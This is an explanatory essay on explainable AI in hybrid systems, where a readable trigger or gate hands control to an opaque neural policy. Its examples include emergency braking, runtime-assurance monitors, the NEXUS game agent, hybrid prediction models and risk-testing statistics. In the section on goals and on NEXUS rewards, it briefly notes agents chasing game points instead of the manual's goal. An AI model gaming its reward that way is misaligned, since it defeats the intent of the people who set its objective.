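# Is it enough to explain when an AI intervenes without explaining how it acts?

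## What does it mean to explain when an AI acts but not how?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of automated systems understandable to people. It exists mainly because of neural networks. A network learns from data by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and an engineer who reads those values learns little about what the network will do. Some designers compromise by using a short, readable rule to determine when the AI steps in and a neural network to determine what happens next. People can then see clearly when the system acts but learn very little about how. Whether that is enough depends on which component takes control when the rule is triggered, what "how" means, and why the person needed the explanation.

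A hypothetical car has an emergency system that tracks the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When that time falls below 1.5 seconds, the system engages, and a neural network then chooses how hard to brake and where to steer. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, the system engages 30 metres away.

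The gate is the part of a system that determines which component is in control, or whether the AI acts at all. The trigger is the condition under which the gate opens or switches control, here "time to collision below 1.5 seconds". The policy is the component that selects actions once it has control, here the neural network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) formally defines a policy π as a mapping from each state s to an action, π(s) = a, or to a probability for each available action, π(a|s). The response is everything the system does after the trigger, including any actions it repeats and the way it stops. Some systems, though not the invented car, also have a fallback controller, which takes over when a check finds the main policy unsafe. A component is interpretable if its builders made it so that a person can follow its actual decision procedure from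 input to output, and opaque if the procedure exists but a person cannot follow it.

In ordinary emergency braking, people can read both the rule that triggers the braking and the logic that controls it. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes current designs as fixed braking logic that starts when a risk measure crosses a threshold, usually a time to collision of 2 seconds. The one-line rule in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) is to brake if a score from the camera image reaches a set value, the obstacle is between 3 and 25 metres away, and the time to collision, less one second, is under 2.5 seconds. The invented car keeps a rule of this kind for the trigger but replaces the braking logic with a network.

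The response has several parts. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, has a standard description of a packaged behaviour, called an "option", which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) defines an option by three parts: an initiation set, meaning the states in which the behaviour may start; a policy; and a termination condition, which assigns to every state the probability that the behaviour ends there. The 1.5-second rule supplies only the initiation set. The description of the car omits the termination condition entirely. The network might give up control once the car has stopped, once the time to collision climbs back above 1.5 seconds, or when the driver grabs the wheel. The car would behave differently in each case, but the same statement of the trigger would be true of all three.

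How an AI acts can also include further decisions about when to act. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) studies the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees. It takes as given the decision of whether and when to start an evasive manoeuvre, which the same researchers had worked on earlier, and evaluates how well the controller carries it out. This depends mostly on timing, because a J-turn is a chain of phases and a controller that switches phase at the wrong moment spoils it.

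### Three arrangements that sound the same

"A readable rule decides when the AI intervenes" is true of at least three kinds of machine.

In the invented car, a human or conventional software drives until the danger appears, and then the trigger switches control to an opaque policy. The whole response is therefore unexplained when it matters most.

A trigger can also take control away from an opaque policy and give it to a fallback controller. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it runs and replacing unsafe commands before they take effect. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for an experimental vehicle in Munich. It responds to the concern that modern driving software relies on neural networks that are hard to inspect and may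 perform badly in rare traffic situations. A second channel has its own laser scanner, a small computer and the authority to brake. It receives the main system's planned path, calculates the strip of road the car's body will sweep, and checks whether any object in that strip blocks the way and whether braking has become urgent. Conclusive evidence on either point is enough to command a stop, and partial evidence on both can also be enough. The output is a yes or no to hard braking. A person can follow both the trigger and the response, but the main system remains unexplained, including why it planned a path that required emergency braking.

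A gate can also choose among several opaque skills. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) built NEXUS, a game-playing agent of this type. Its rule "oxygen is low" sends a submarine to the surface, and a neural network steers. An opaque network is in control at every moment of the game, but the readable rules also run continuously, so an observer always knows which skill is active. The driver of the invented car knows less than that one second after the trigger. Emunds and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how any skill works, and this remains unexplained.

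A product description can easily leave out these differences. In danger, a system with a fallback controller shifts control towards the part people can read, while the invented car shifts it away from that part.

### Four meanings of "how"

Suppose the invented car has engaged, braked at 60 per cent and steered four degrees to the left, and somebody asks how it acted.

People who ask how an AI acted may only want to know what it did, which a data recorder can show. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, classes this as a "what" question, answered by describing which outputs go with given inputs. However, one log entry covers a single instant, and the response is a sequence. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. An explanation at one level does not carry over to the others. For example, the log of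 one swerve does not show what the network would do the next day in the rain.

They may want to know what goal the action served. The trainers could have rewarded the network for avoiding all contact or for protecting the people inside the car, and either goal might produce the same four degrees of steering. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) point out that explanations built from the conditions for an action ("when do you do this?") leave out the agent's goals. They add questions about what the agent is trying to do and how it plans to do it. Their method infers goals from observed behaviour, and they concede that attributing an intention to an opaque agent may be formally wrong even where it is useful. Documents can also be a poor guide to an agent's goals. According to the submarine game's manual, the object is to rescue divers, but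 agents that learn from the game's points can end up only shooting enemies.

Third, they may mean what limits the car obeyed. For example, separate software might cap every steering command at five degrees, whatever the network outputs. This is a response limit, an enforced bound on what the policy may do once triggered, such as a maximum force or number of repetitions. Engineers can state and test such a bound without knowing the network's goal or inner workings. It hardly counts as an explanation in the everyday sense, which may be why discussions of explainability tend to leave it out.

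Or they may want the computation that produced the command. Zednik reserves the word "how" for the intermediate states and steps between input and output, which an investigator can find only by looking inside the system. He describes a study by Hupkes and colleagues that shows how much this question can differ from the other three. They examined networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A system could work out each bracket once it closes, or it could keep a running total from left to right and flip signs as needed. Both routes end at −1, so inputs and answers alone can't show which one a network uses. But just after the 3, a system on the bracket route should hold −1, and one on the running-total route should hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained small secondary networks to read the main network's internal activity and found that the activity fit the running total better.

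Manufacturers can truthfully say that they explain when a system acts but not how, even though some explain much more than others. One that publishes only the trigger has explained almost nothing about the response. Adding the training goal and the steering limit explains a good deal, even if the manufacturer withholds or does not know the computation behind it.

### Built to be read, or explained afterwards

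The 1.5-second rule is interpretable in a strict sense, because the car runs the same rule that people read. The distance and speed it uses may still come from an opaque vision system, in which case only the rule itself is readable. By contrast, many explanations of neural networks are separate, simpler models that researchers train to imitate the network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explanations of black box models. Such "explanations must be wrong", because one that always matched the original model could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's outputs can rely on different factors. If a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record,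 an explanation could reproduce its predictions using race, which correlates with both, even though the model never used race.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) with 199 nodes to imitate a neural controller for a power grid. A person can inspect the tree, but it picks the network's top choice in only 78.3 per cent of test states. Agreement rises to 99.9 per cent when the comparison allows the top three actions, so the tree conveys the network's general tendencies well but is a poor guide to why the network took a particular action.

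An operator could also discard the network and run the tree instead. The tree would then be interpretable in the strict sense, and its performance would matter rather than its fidelity to the network. That performance varies a lot by task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that the tree matched its network on a simple car-on-a-hill problem (both scored 94) but scored far lower on a simulated running robot (5,023 against 8,898).

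### Why engineers split the system

Neural networks are attractive for controlling how a system responds because good responses can be complicated. In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2025) observe that most emergency braking systems respond only to the vehicle in front, which can cause a pile-up from behind. They trained a neural controller on the positions, speeds and accelerations of the cars ahead and behind. In simulated highway scenes with three braking vehicles, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 36.77 per cent for a method from federal highway guidance.

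That sort of skill can be written out as rules, but it takes many of them. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) converted neural controllers into trees with about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at one depth setting and about 4,200 at a larger one. Rules for switching stay short. In the submarine game, Emunds and colleagues' system uses 2 to 4 rules and at most 3 condition checks per decision, while an earlier system that chose every movement by rule used 16 rules and an average of 23.56 checks. Their count leaves out the neural skills, which still hold most of the complexity.

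A patient reader could get through sixteen rules. Size is also only a rough measure of readability. According to the study of tree pruning, a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. The trees with thousands of nodes are better evidence that action-by-action rules are too hard for people to read.

Rudin would dispute that a model must be opaque to perform well. On tables of data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records, simple models often do as well as complex ones, and Rudin thinks the belief in a trade-off has stopped many researchers from trying them. The argument is strong for one-off predictions but weaker for continuous control, where the running robot lost more than 40 per cent of its score when a tree replaced the network. Still, nobody should assume that a particular braking task needs a network before trying a simpler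 model.

### Enough for what?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of an explanation only relative to a specific decision. A decision consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s. The value of a piece of information is the best expected utility a decision-maker could reach with it, minus the best they could reach without it. An ideal reasoner who already had the model's inputs and output would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them, so any benefit comes from helping real people use what they could not have worked out unaided.

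For the invented car there are at least five purposes, and they belong to different people.

Whoever decides if the car may go on the road is responsible for preventing harm. Limits and test results bear directly on that decision, while the computation matters mainly if it exposes a danger that testing missed. The driver and the cyclist in the next lane need to predict the car's behaviour. If they know what triggers an intervention, they can anticipate that the car is about to act, but to get out of the way they also need to know what it will do.

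Contesting a decision differs from checking that a system is reliable. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. Developers have to show that the system is reliable overall, while a person contesting a past decision has to find the error in that decision. An excellent track record therefore doesn't show that a particular swerve was correct. An explanation may not give the person enough to contest it either. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes four levels of contestability and finds that explanations, even with human intuition added, reach only the lowest two.

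Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI fails without malfunctioning. According to the stunt-driving study, a learned controller can fail this way on a road surface it was never tuned for. An investigator then has no faulty part to blame and has to ask who put the network in charge of that situation, and on what evidence. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) raises a related objection to Zednik, whose scheme matches each group with the knowledge it lacks. The paper argues that explanations also have to meet social and ethical demands.

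Understanding the computation matters most for repairing faults, which is why Zednik assigns the "how" questions mainly to the people who build and maintain a system. An engineer who understands only the trigger can change the threshold from 1.5 seconds to 2 or disconnect the network. To correct a bad swerve, the engineer must either find the internal step that produced it or retrain the network and test it again without learning what was wrong.

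## How much does knowing the trigger tell you about the risk?

Whoever approves the invented car for the road has to estimate how often it will hurt somebody, and the readable trigger helps with one part of that estimate. Divide the car's hours into those in which the gate opens, giving the network control at some point, and those in which it stays closed. Then:

P(harm) = P(gate open) × P(harm given open) + P(gate closed) × P(harm given closed)

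Suppose the system intervenes once every 1,000 hours, and harm occurs in one in a million of the other hours. The total risk then depends on how often an intervention ends in harm.

| Engagements ending in harm | Harm in hours with an engagement (per million hours driven) | Harm in all other hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

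A car in the 10% row is about fifty times as dangerous as a car in the 0.1% row. Both use the same 1.5-second rule, and the manufacturer could print the same explanation in both manuals.

Real safety assessments use a longer version of this formula. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. For brief dangers, such as a car cutting in, the formula multiplies four numbers: how often the situation occurs, the probability that the system then behaves hazardously, the probability that this causes a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. Data from customers' cars can supply the first number, but the others need separate evidence.

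Engineers could count how often a gate opens even if they couldn't read its rule, because a log records each opening. A readable rule also lets them predict where the gate will open and how the count might change, for example if the car moves from empty roads to dense traffic.

With some physics, we can also use the rule to work out how hard the network's task is, though not what the network will do. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, the figure in one of Werling and colleagues' examples, and we ignore reaction delays, it needs 28.6 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The system engages at 30 metres, so full braking just avoids the lorry. Above 21 metres per second (76 km/h), braking alone can't prevent the crash, and the network has to steer.

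### The limit that the gate does set

The last row of the table holds for any network, however bad. The policy has no control in 999 hours out of 1,000, so it can cause harm in at most one. Werling and colleagues use the same worst case to sort hazards. They set the probability of hazardous behaviour to 1, and if the resulting risk is a small fraction of what they can accept, they place no requirement on how the system behaves in that situation. Knowing the trigger can therefore be enough when the gate opens very rarely or the policy can do little damage. For the invented car, the limit is too loose to be much use. The gate would have to open in only one hour in a million to keep the worst case as low as the risk in other hours.

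How much the trigger limits harm also depends on which component gets control. For the submarine game, Emunds and colleagues report that the surfacing network runs in 7 per cent of steps in one version of their agent. This limits the harm that this one skill can do, but other networks steer in the remaining 93 per cent. There is no such limit in the experimental vehicle in Munich, where the opaque system drives until the gate opens.

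A high total doesn't show that the network increases the risk, either. In every hour with an engagement, an obstacle was 1.5 seconds away. If unaided drivers would crash in 30% of those hours, disconnecting the network in the 10% row would raise the total from 101 to 301 per million. This is why BMW's criterion is that the system must injure people less often than human drivers do, with a margin to spare.

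### Three hundred harmless engagements

Engineers can sometimes prove limits on what a policy will do. Otherwise they have to test it and count how often it causes harm. If each engagement ends in harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n harmless engagements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent, that chance falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. So about 300 harmless engagements in a row support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that fewer than 1 per cent end in harm.

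The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because surgeons might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation was safe.

The invented car engages once in 1,000 hours, so 300 engagements take 300,000 hours, or 125 days of non-stop driving by 100 cars. If all 300 were harmless, that would show only that the car is no worse than the 1% row. Ruling out the 10% row takes 29 harmless engagements, or 29,000 hours, while reaching the 0.1% row takes about 3,000, or three million hours.

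One harmful engagement raises the number of engagements needed for the 1 per cent claim from about 300 to about 475. Engineers may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright against restarting the count, because it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. That caution seems especially apt for a neural network, because retraining can also change responses that were harmless before.

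Knowing the trigger does not shorten a test in ordinary driving. If 1 per cent of engagements end in harm, they add 10 harmful hours per million. Showing a rate that low takes 3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 hours. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for whole cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often than American drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

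In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the safety specialist Phil Koopman called that paper dated because much work has since been done on the limits of such calculations. One limit is that they assume every trial has the same probability of failure, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as the simple approach. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a learned model's failure probability relative to how often each input occurs. By that definition, 300 harmless engagements on dry summer roads leave the risk in winter unknown.

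The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). After 300 harmless engagements, this gives 0.33 per cent and brings the car's total to about 4 per million hours instead of 11. The choice matters most when engineers multiply several such numbers, because the pessimism of the rule of three then compounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to starting assumptions that claim no prior knowledge, and recommends using everything already known. Werling's formula makes such an assumption by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. For an opaque network, though, engineers may have little prior knowledge to use.

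### Creating the danger on purpose

When testers can read the trigger, they can save time by creating triggered states instead of waiting for them. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a rare situation in which an object intrudes into the car's lane. Testers re-enact it 1,000 times on a track, under conditions drawn from real traffic data, to measure how often the sensors miss the object. A simulation of 100,000 such encounters then gives a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 in 100,000. The situation occurs 0.02 times per hour, so the rate is 1.12 such injuries per million hours. In the example, this is roughly ten times too high, so the engineers have to change the design.

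If harm is rare even in triggered states, testers can use importance sampling, which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes as a prominent method for autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance. Testers simulate dangerous variants of those states more often than they occur in reality, then give each result proportionally less weight. If icy roads come up twenty times as often in the simulation as in traffic, each icy run counts for one twentieth.

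Simulation can also produce a precise but wrong answer. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. They point out that repetition reduces sampling error but not errors in the model, and that tests sharing such an error are not independent evidence. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a million harmless engagements would still give an upper limit of three in a million on the rate of harm, by the rule of three, but that limit would not apply to the real car. A small timing error can also change the result of a test near a braking threshold, where every engagement of the invented car begins.

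Testers also need to know more than the trigger to choose the right states to test. The rule "time to collision below 1.5 seconds" covers both a car approaching a stationary lorry at 72 km/h and a car rolling towards a garage wall at walking pace, but it does not show how common each case is. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not directly show how often those failures would occur on the road.

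### Where the formula misleads

The policy's own actions can reopen the gate, so how often it opens depends partly on how well the policy responds, although the formula appears to treat the two as separate. The network might swerve around the lorry and end up 1.2 seconds from a van in the next lane. If each engagement leads to another with probability r, one outside danger produces 1/(1 − r) engagements on average, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. The extra engagements mostly fall within the same hour, so the gate still opens in about one hour of 1,000, but when r is 0.9 the harm in that hour may be roughly ten times as high. Replaying recorded traffic would not reveal the problem, because the car's actions cannot change a recording.

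In the submarine game, this feedback is part of the design. The agent may surface when oxygen is low or when it has collected all the divers, and the second condition depends on how well another network collects divers. If the researchers retrained that network, the share of steps in which the surfacing skill runs might change from 7 per cent, even though the rules stayed the same.

A readable condition also depends on accurate inputs. The car applies the 1.5-second rule to an estimate of the distance to the lorry. If the estimate is 10 metres too long, the system engages at 20 metres instead of 30. Even with full braking, the car then hits the lorry at √(20² − 2 × 7 × 20) ≈ 11 metres per second, or 39 km/h, despite following its published rule exactly. A false reading can also trigger the system when there is no danger, and keep triggering it, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

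If the sensors miss the lorry, the gate stays closed, and the crash counts towards P(harm given closed). If the gate never opened, the policy could cause no harm, but it couldn't protect anyone either.

Extra sensors can help, as in another of Werling and colleagues' examples, where the car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. The sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, so the combined system has an estimated 1.1 in 100,000 chance of failing to react. Testers who ignored how the sensors are combined would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and thick fog could affect several at once.

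A vision network that supplies the inputs will also make mistakes. Emunds and colleagues avoided these in their main experiments by giving the agent the positions of objects directly. They also tested it with 10 per cent of detections missing and random errors in the rest. In the submarine game, every method they tested lost a significant part of its performance when the errors appeared only after training. Agents that had trained with the errors lost little, and in a second game the errors seemed to help. The rules were equally readable in every case, so their readability did not indicate how well the agent would handle the errors.

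Finally, a single trigger can start a long engagement. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes the standard practice of counting failures per use for parts that work rarely and per hour for parts that work continuously. Counting per use treats a two-second engagement and a 200-second engagement as equal. If the network has a 0.05 per cent chance of causing harm in each second of control, the short engagement carries a risk of 0.1 per cent and the long one 9.5 per cent. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the safest row and the third row of the table, even though the trigger and the network are the same.

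How long the response lasts depends on the rule for ending it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish "latched" systems, which keep control until a specified release condition holds, from "unlatched" ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe state. A latched network could keep driving long after the lorry is behind it, while an unlatched one could give up control early and have to re-engage moments later. An unlatched network might also stop the car in a motorway lane and hand back control, and another vehicle might hit the car a minute later. An investigator who counted only harm during engagements would leave that collision out.

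## How do hybrid designs make the gate readable and leave the rest opaque?

Engineers can keep a gate short by giving it little to decide and leaving the complexity to the components behind it. Some game-playing agents, prediction models and power-grid controllers work this way. These systems differ in how much of the gate people can read and in which cases reach the opaque part.

### A submarine with three skills

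NEXUS, the agent that Emunds and colleagues built, plays the submarine game *Seaquest* by repeating the same steps. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which the game itself supplied in the main experiments. A set of rules then selects one of three skills. The selected skill, a neural network, chooses a joystick action.

In the fully symbolic version, the rules apply in this order:

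1. If oxygen is below 10 or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is within 40 pixels, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

Only one line can apply at a time, so an observer can trace every choice of skill to a single rule. For each skill n, a network then estimates Qₙ(s, a), the skill's expected total reward if it takes action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The skill takes the action with the highest estimate. An observer can understand that step, but not how the network arrived at the estimates.

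Each skill has its own reward, written as a few lines of code, so people can also read what the training encouraged. Surfacing earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills. Fighting earns a point when the game score rises and loses one when the submarine is destroyed. The label "fight enemies" is more specific than the reward, which does not mention enemies. A network that found another way to raise the score would earn just as much.

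During training, all three networks learn from every step, even when another skill is in control. Emunds and colleagues also trained a single network and let the same rules switch its reward from moment to moment. It played much worse, which suggests that the separate networks matter as well as the readable goals.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed the skills, rewards and rules after reading the game manual. It suggested a fourth skill, avoiding obstacles, and gave it top priority. The researchers dropped that skill, set the thresholds and put surfacing first. People can change a readable gate in this way by editing a few lines, whereas changing how the submarine surfaces means retraining a network.

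The rules also determine when a skill stops. A standard option, the packaged behaviour that Sutton, Precup and Singh described, runs until its own termination condition is met. NEXUS has no separate termination condition because its rules select a skill again at every step. A reader of the four lines therefore knows both when surfacing begins and when it ends, whereas the invented car's 1.5-second rule doesn't specify when the intervention ends.

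### When the rules allow more than one skill

A fixed order of priority can be clumsy. If oxygen is low and a shark is close, the better choice may depend on how low and how close, and writing rules for every combination would soon make the list long. Emunds and colleagues therefore built a neurosymbolic version, in which the rules only narrow the choice. The rules always permit fighting, and they permit rescuing when a diver is available and surfacing when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. Another network then estimates how much game reward each permitted skill would bring, and the agent uses the skill with the highest estimate.

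In this version, "oxygen is low" no longer means that the submarine will surface. The surfacing skill ran in 70 per cent of the steps in which the rules permitted it, and the rescuing skill in only 30 per cent. Rescuing took up 20 per cent of all steps, so the rules must have permitted it in about two thirds of all steps (0.20 ÷ 0.30). They permitted fighting in those steps too, so the network made the final choice of skill for at least two thirds of the game.

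When the researchers replaced the network's choice among the permitted skills with a random pick, performance dropped notably. Each random pick lasted at least 20 steps, so slower switching may account for some of the drop. Still, calling this gate a pair of readable rules would be misleading, because a reader can reliably tell from the rules what the agent will not do, such as surface with plenty of oxygen and divers still to collect, but usually not what it will do.

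### What the rule counts measure

The earlier system that chose every movement by rule is NUDGE, which Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues published in 2023. One of its rules makes the submarine fire to the right if it is facing right and a visible enemy is to its right at the same depth. The 16 rules contain 46 conditions. A reader working down the list needs 1 check to reach the first outcome and 46 to reach the last, with an average of 23.56.

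The same calculation for the symbolic version of NEXUS gives paths of 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, which average 3. The neurosymbolic version has 2 rules and averages 2.5 checks. These averages weight every path equally, however often the agent uses it in play.

Because the counts leave out the networks, the neurosymbolic version, in which a network makes most of the final choices, scores as simpler than the symbolic one. An agent with no rules would score zero, the best possible result. The counts are fair evidence that people can follow the symbolic gate, but we can't use them to rank whole agents by how understandable they are.

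Emunds and colleagues did not test whether people understand the agent. They leave a user study to future work and rely on older findings that people can hold about seven items in mind. Their claims cover only why the agent selects a skill and what the skill's training rewards.

### Did the readable gate improve play?

The number of divers rescued measures how well an agent pursues the goal in the game manual rather than points. Emunds and colleagues counted rescues in the ordinary game and in an easier version without enemies, which the agents had not played in training.

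| Agent | What people can read | Divers, ordinary game | Divers, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (one network) | Nothing | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| PQN (one network) | Nothing | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, neural gate | Each skill's reward | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, neurosymbolic gate | Rewards and limits on the choice | 10.8 | 15.3 |
| NEXUS, symbolic gate | Rewards and the whole gate | 12.4 | 41.0 |
| NUDGE | Rules for every movement | 4.1 | 7.3 |
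| BlendRL (rules mixed with a network) | The rule-based part | 15.8 | 55.6 |

The three versions of NEXUS rescued more divers the more readable their gates were. The difference was small in the ordinary game, where results varied between training runs, but large in the game without enemies. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which switch off skills that the easier game does not need.

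Results in a second game, *Kangaroo*, are more mixed. Removing the threats cut the symbolic version's progress from 84 to 52 per cent of the level, and the neurosymbolic version's from 86 to 72 per cent. NUDGE and BlendRL completed the level on average in both forms of the game. BlendRL also rescued the most divers, although its results varied enormously. Emunds and colleagues attribute the two systems' success in the easier games to extensive hand-written logic. That explanation is plausible, but it means that people can write good rules for individual movements if they put in the work. Leaving the skills opaque saves labour, but these games do not show that it is necessary.

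### Handing over only the difficult cases

Researchers had already worked out a similar division for one-off predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Wang and Lin (*Hybrid Predictive Model*, 2019) start from an existing black box and look for cases where it is "overkill". Their hybrid first tries a set of rules for "yes", then a set for "no", and sends the case to the black box if no rule applies. People can read the condition that triggers the black box, but they learn little from it, because it is only that none of the rules applied.

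Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define such a hybrid by three parts, ⟨h_c, h_s, Ω⟩: a complex model, a simple model, and the region of cases that belongs to the simple one. For a case x,

f(x) = h_s(x) if x is in Ω, and f(x) = h_c(x) otherwise.

Coverage is the probability that a case falls in Ω, which engineers estimate as the share of cases the simple model handles. Both papers call it "transparency". Coverage is 1 for a fully interpretable model and 0 for a black box.

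Letting a simple model handle some cases need not reduce accuracy. Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with a map of 36 small squares, each coloured in one of two colours. A complex model that colours each square separately has 2³⁶ possible colourings. If a simple model colours the middle 16 squares as four larger blocks, each a single colour, 2²⁴ remain. With fewer options, training is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. Their theory implies that the best coverage, the share of cases the simple model handles, lies somewhere between 0 and 1, although they warn that the exact values come from a loose bound and do not carry over to real tasks. In experiments, their method, HybridCORELS, matched or beat a black box alone while answering some cases by rule. Users can also set its coverage, which earlier methods did not reliably allow because their random searches gave different results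 from run to run.

Coverage measures how often a hybrid's readable model produces the answer, not how good the answers are or how much depends on them. Two hybrids can give the same answer to every case and still have different coverage, because wherever the rules and the black box agree, the designer can move cases from one to the other without changing any decision.

Suppose a hospital uses a hybrid to decide which of 10,000 emergency patients can go home, and its coverage is 80 per cent:

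| | Patients | Error rate | Errors | Errors causing serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 2 |
| Opaque network | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 60 |

The network handles a fifth of the patients but makes three quarters of the errors and causes 60 of the 62 serious harms. An auditor who read every rule and corrected every mistake would prevent only two of those harms.

The numbers are invented, but training pushes hybrids in this direction. Wang and Lin's objective rewards accuracy, simple rules and high coverage, and counts every error equally. The easiest way to raise coverage is to give the rules the cases they can already decide well, such as sprained ankles, and leave cases like chest pain with an ambiguous test result to the network.

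The network can still be a good choice for those patients. If the rules had also decided the difficult 2,000 and got 15 per cent of them wrong, they would have made 300 errors instead of 120. A hospital could also reserve the readable model for the most dangerous decisions and accept lower coverage or more errors. Anyone assessing a hybrid needs to know the errors and harms on each side of the gate, because these can vary widely at the same 80 per cent coverage.

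### Opaque gates and readable experts

A hybrid can also leave the gate opaque and make the rest readable. A mixture of experts is a set of models with a gate that assigns each case to one or more of them. In *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022) built versions with readable experts and a gate that is either readable or a neural network. When both the experts and the gate are readable, the complete model for one electricity forecast fits in a few lines. Two formulas score the experts, and the expert with the higher score makes the forecast with its own formula.

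On a harder task, forecasting sales for the Rossmann chain of shops, Ismail and colleagues measured how much a readable gate reduces accuracy. A single decision tree had a typical error of 1,181, against 458 for a neural network. Twenty trees had an error of 821 with a readable gate and 548 with a neural gate. Choosing the right expert was a large part of the problem, and with the neural gate, people could read everything except that choice. On several other forecasting tasks, the readable gate did about as well as the neural one, but the Rossmann result shows that designers can't assume "when" is easier than "how".

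Ismail and colleagues also tried a hybrid that sends easy cases to readable experts and difficult ones to an existing network. The readable experts handled 43 per cent of cases, and the hybrid's error was 452, slightly lower than that of the network alone. The gate in that version was a neural network, so people could read how an easy case was forecast but not why it had counted as easy. With a readable gate, the experts handled 40 per cent of cases and the error rose to 487.

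Unlike the work on NEXUS, this study tested people. Fifteen participants predicted whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay the same when an input changed. They were right 69 per cent of the time with the experts' formulas and 42 per cent of the time with a popular method for explaining a black box afterwards. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. The benefit came from reading how the model calculates its answer, which NEXUS leaves opaque.

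*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) widens the choice of readable experts by combining shallow decision trees with models that separate classes by a straight line or a curved boundary. The gate uses a simple formula to weight each expert. On artificial datasets, the mixture performed about as well as random forests, a strong but less readable method. It scored 94 per cent against 95 on one dataset and 69 against 64 on another. On three of the eight datasets, the gate sent every case to the same expert, so there was no choice between experts to explain. In such cases the researchers also trained that expert alone and reported the better of the two results, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

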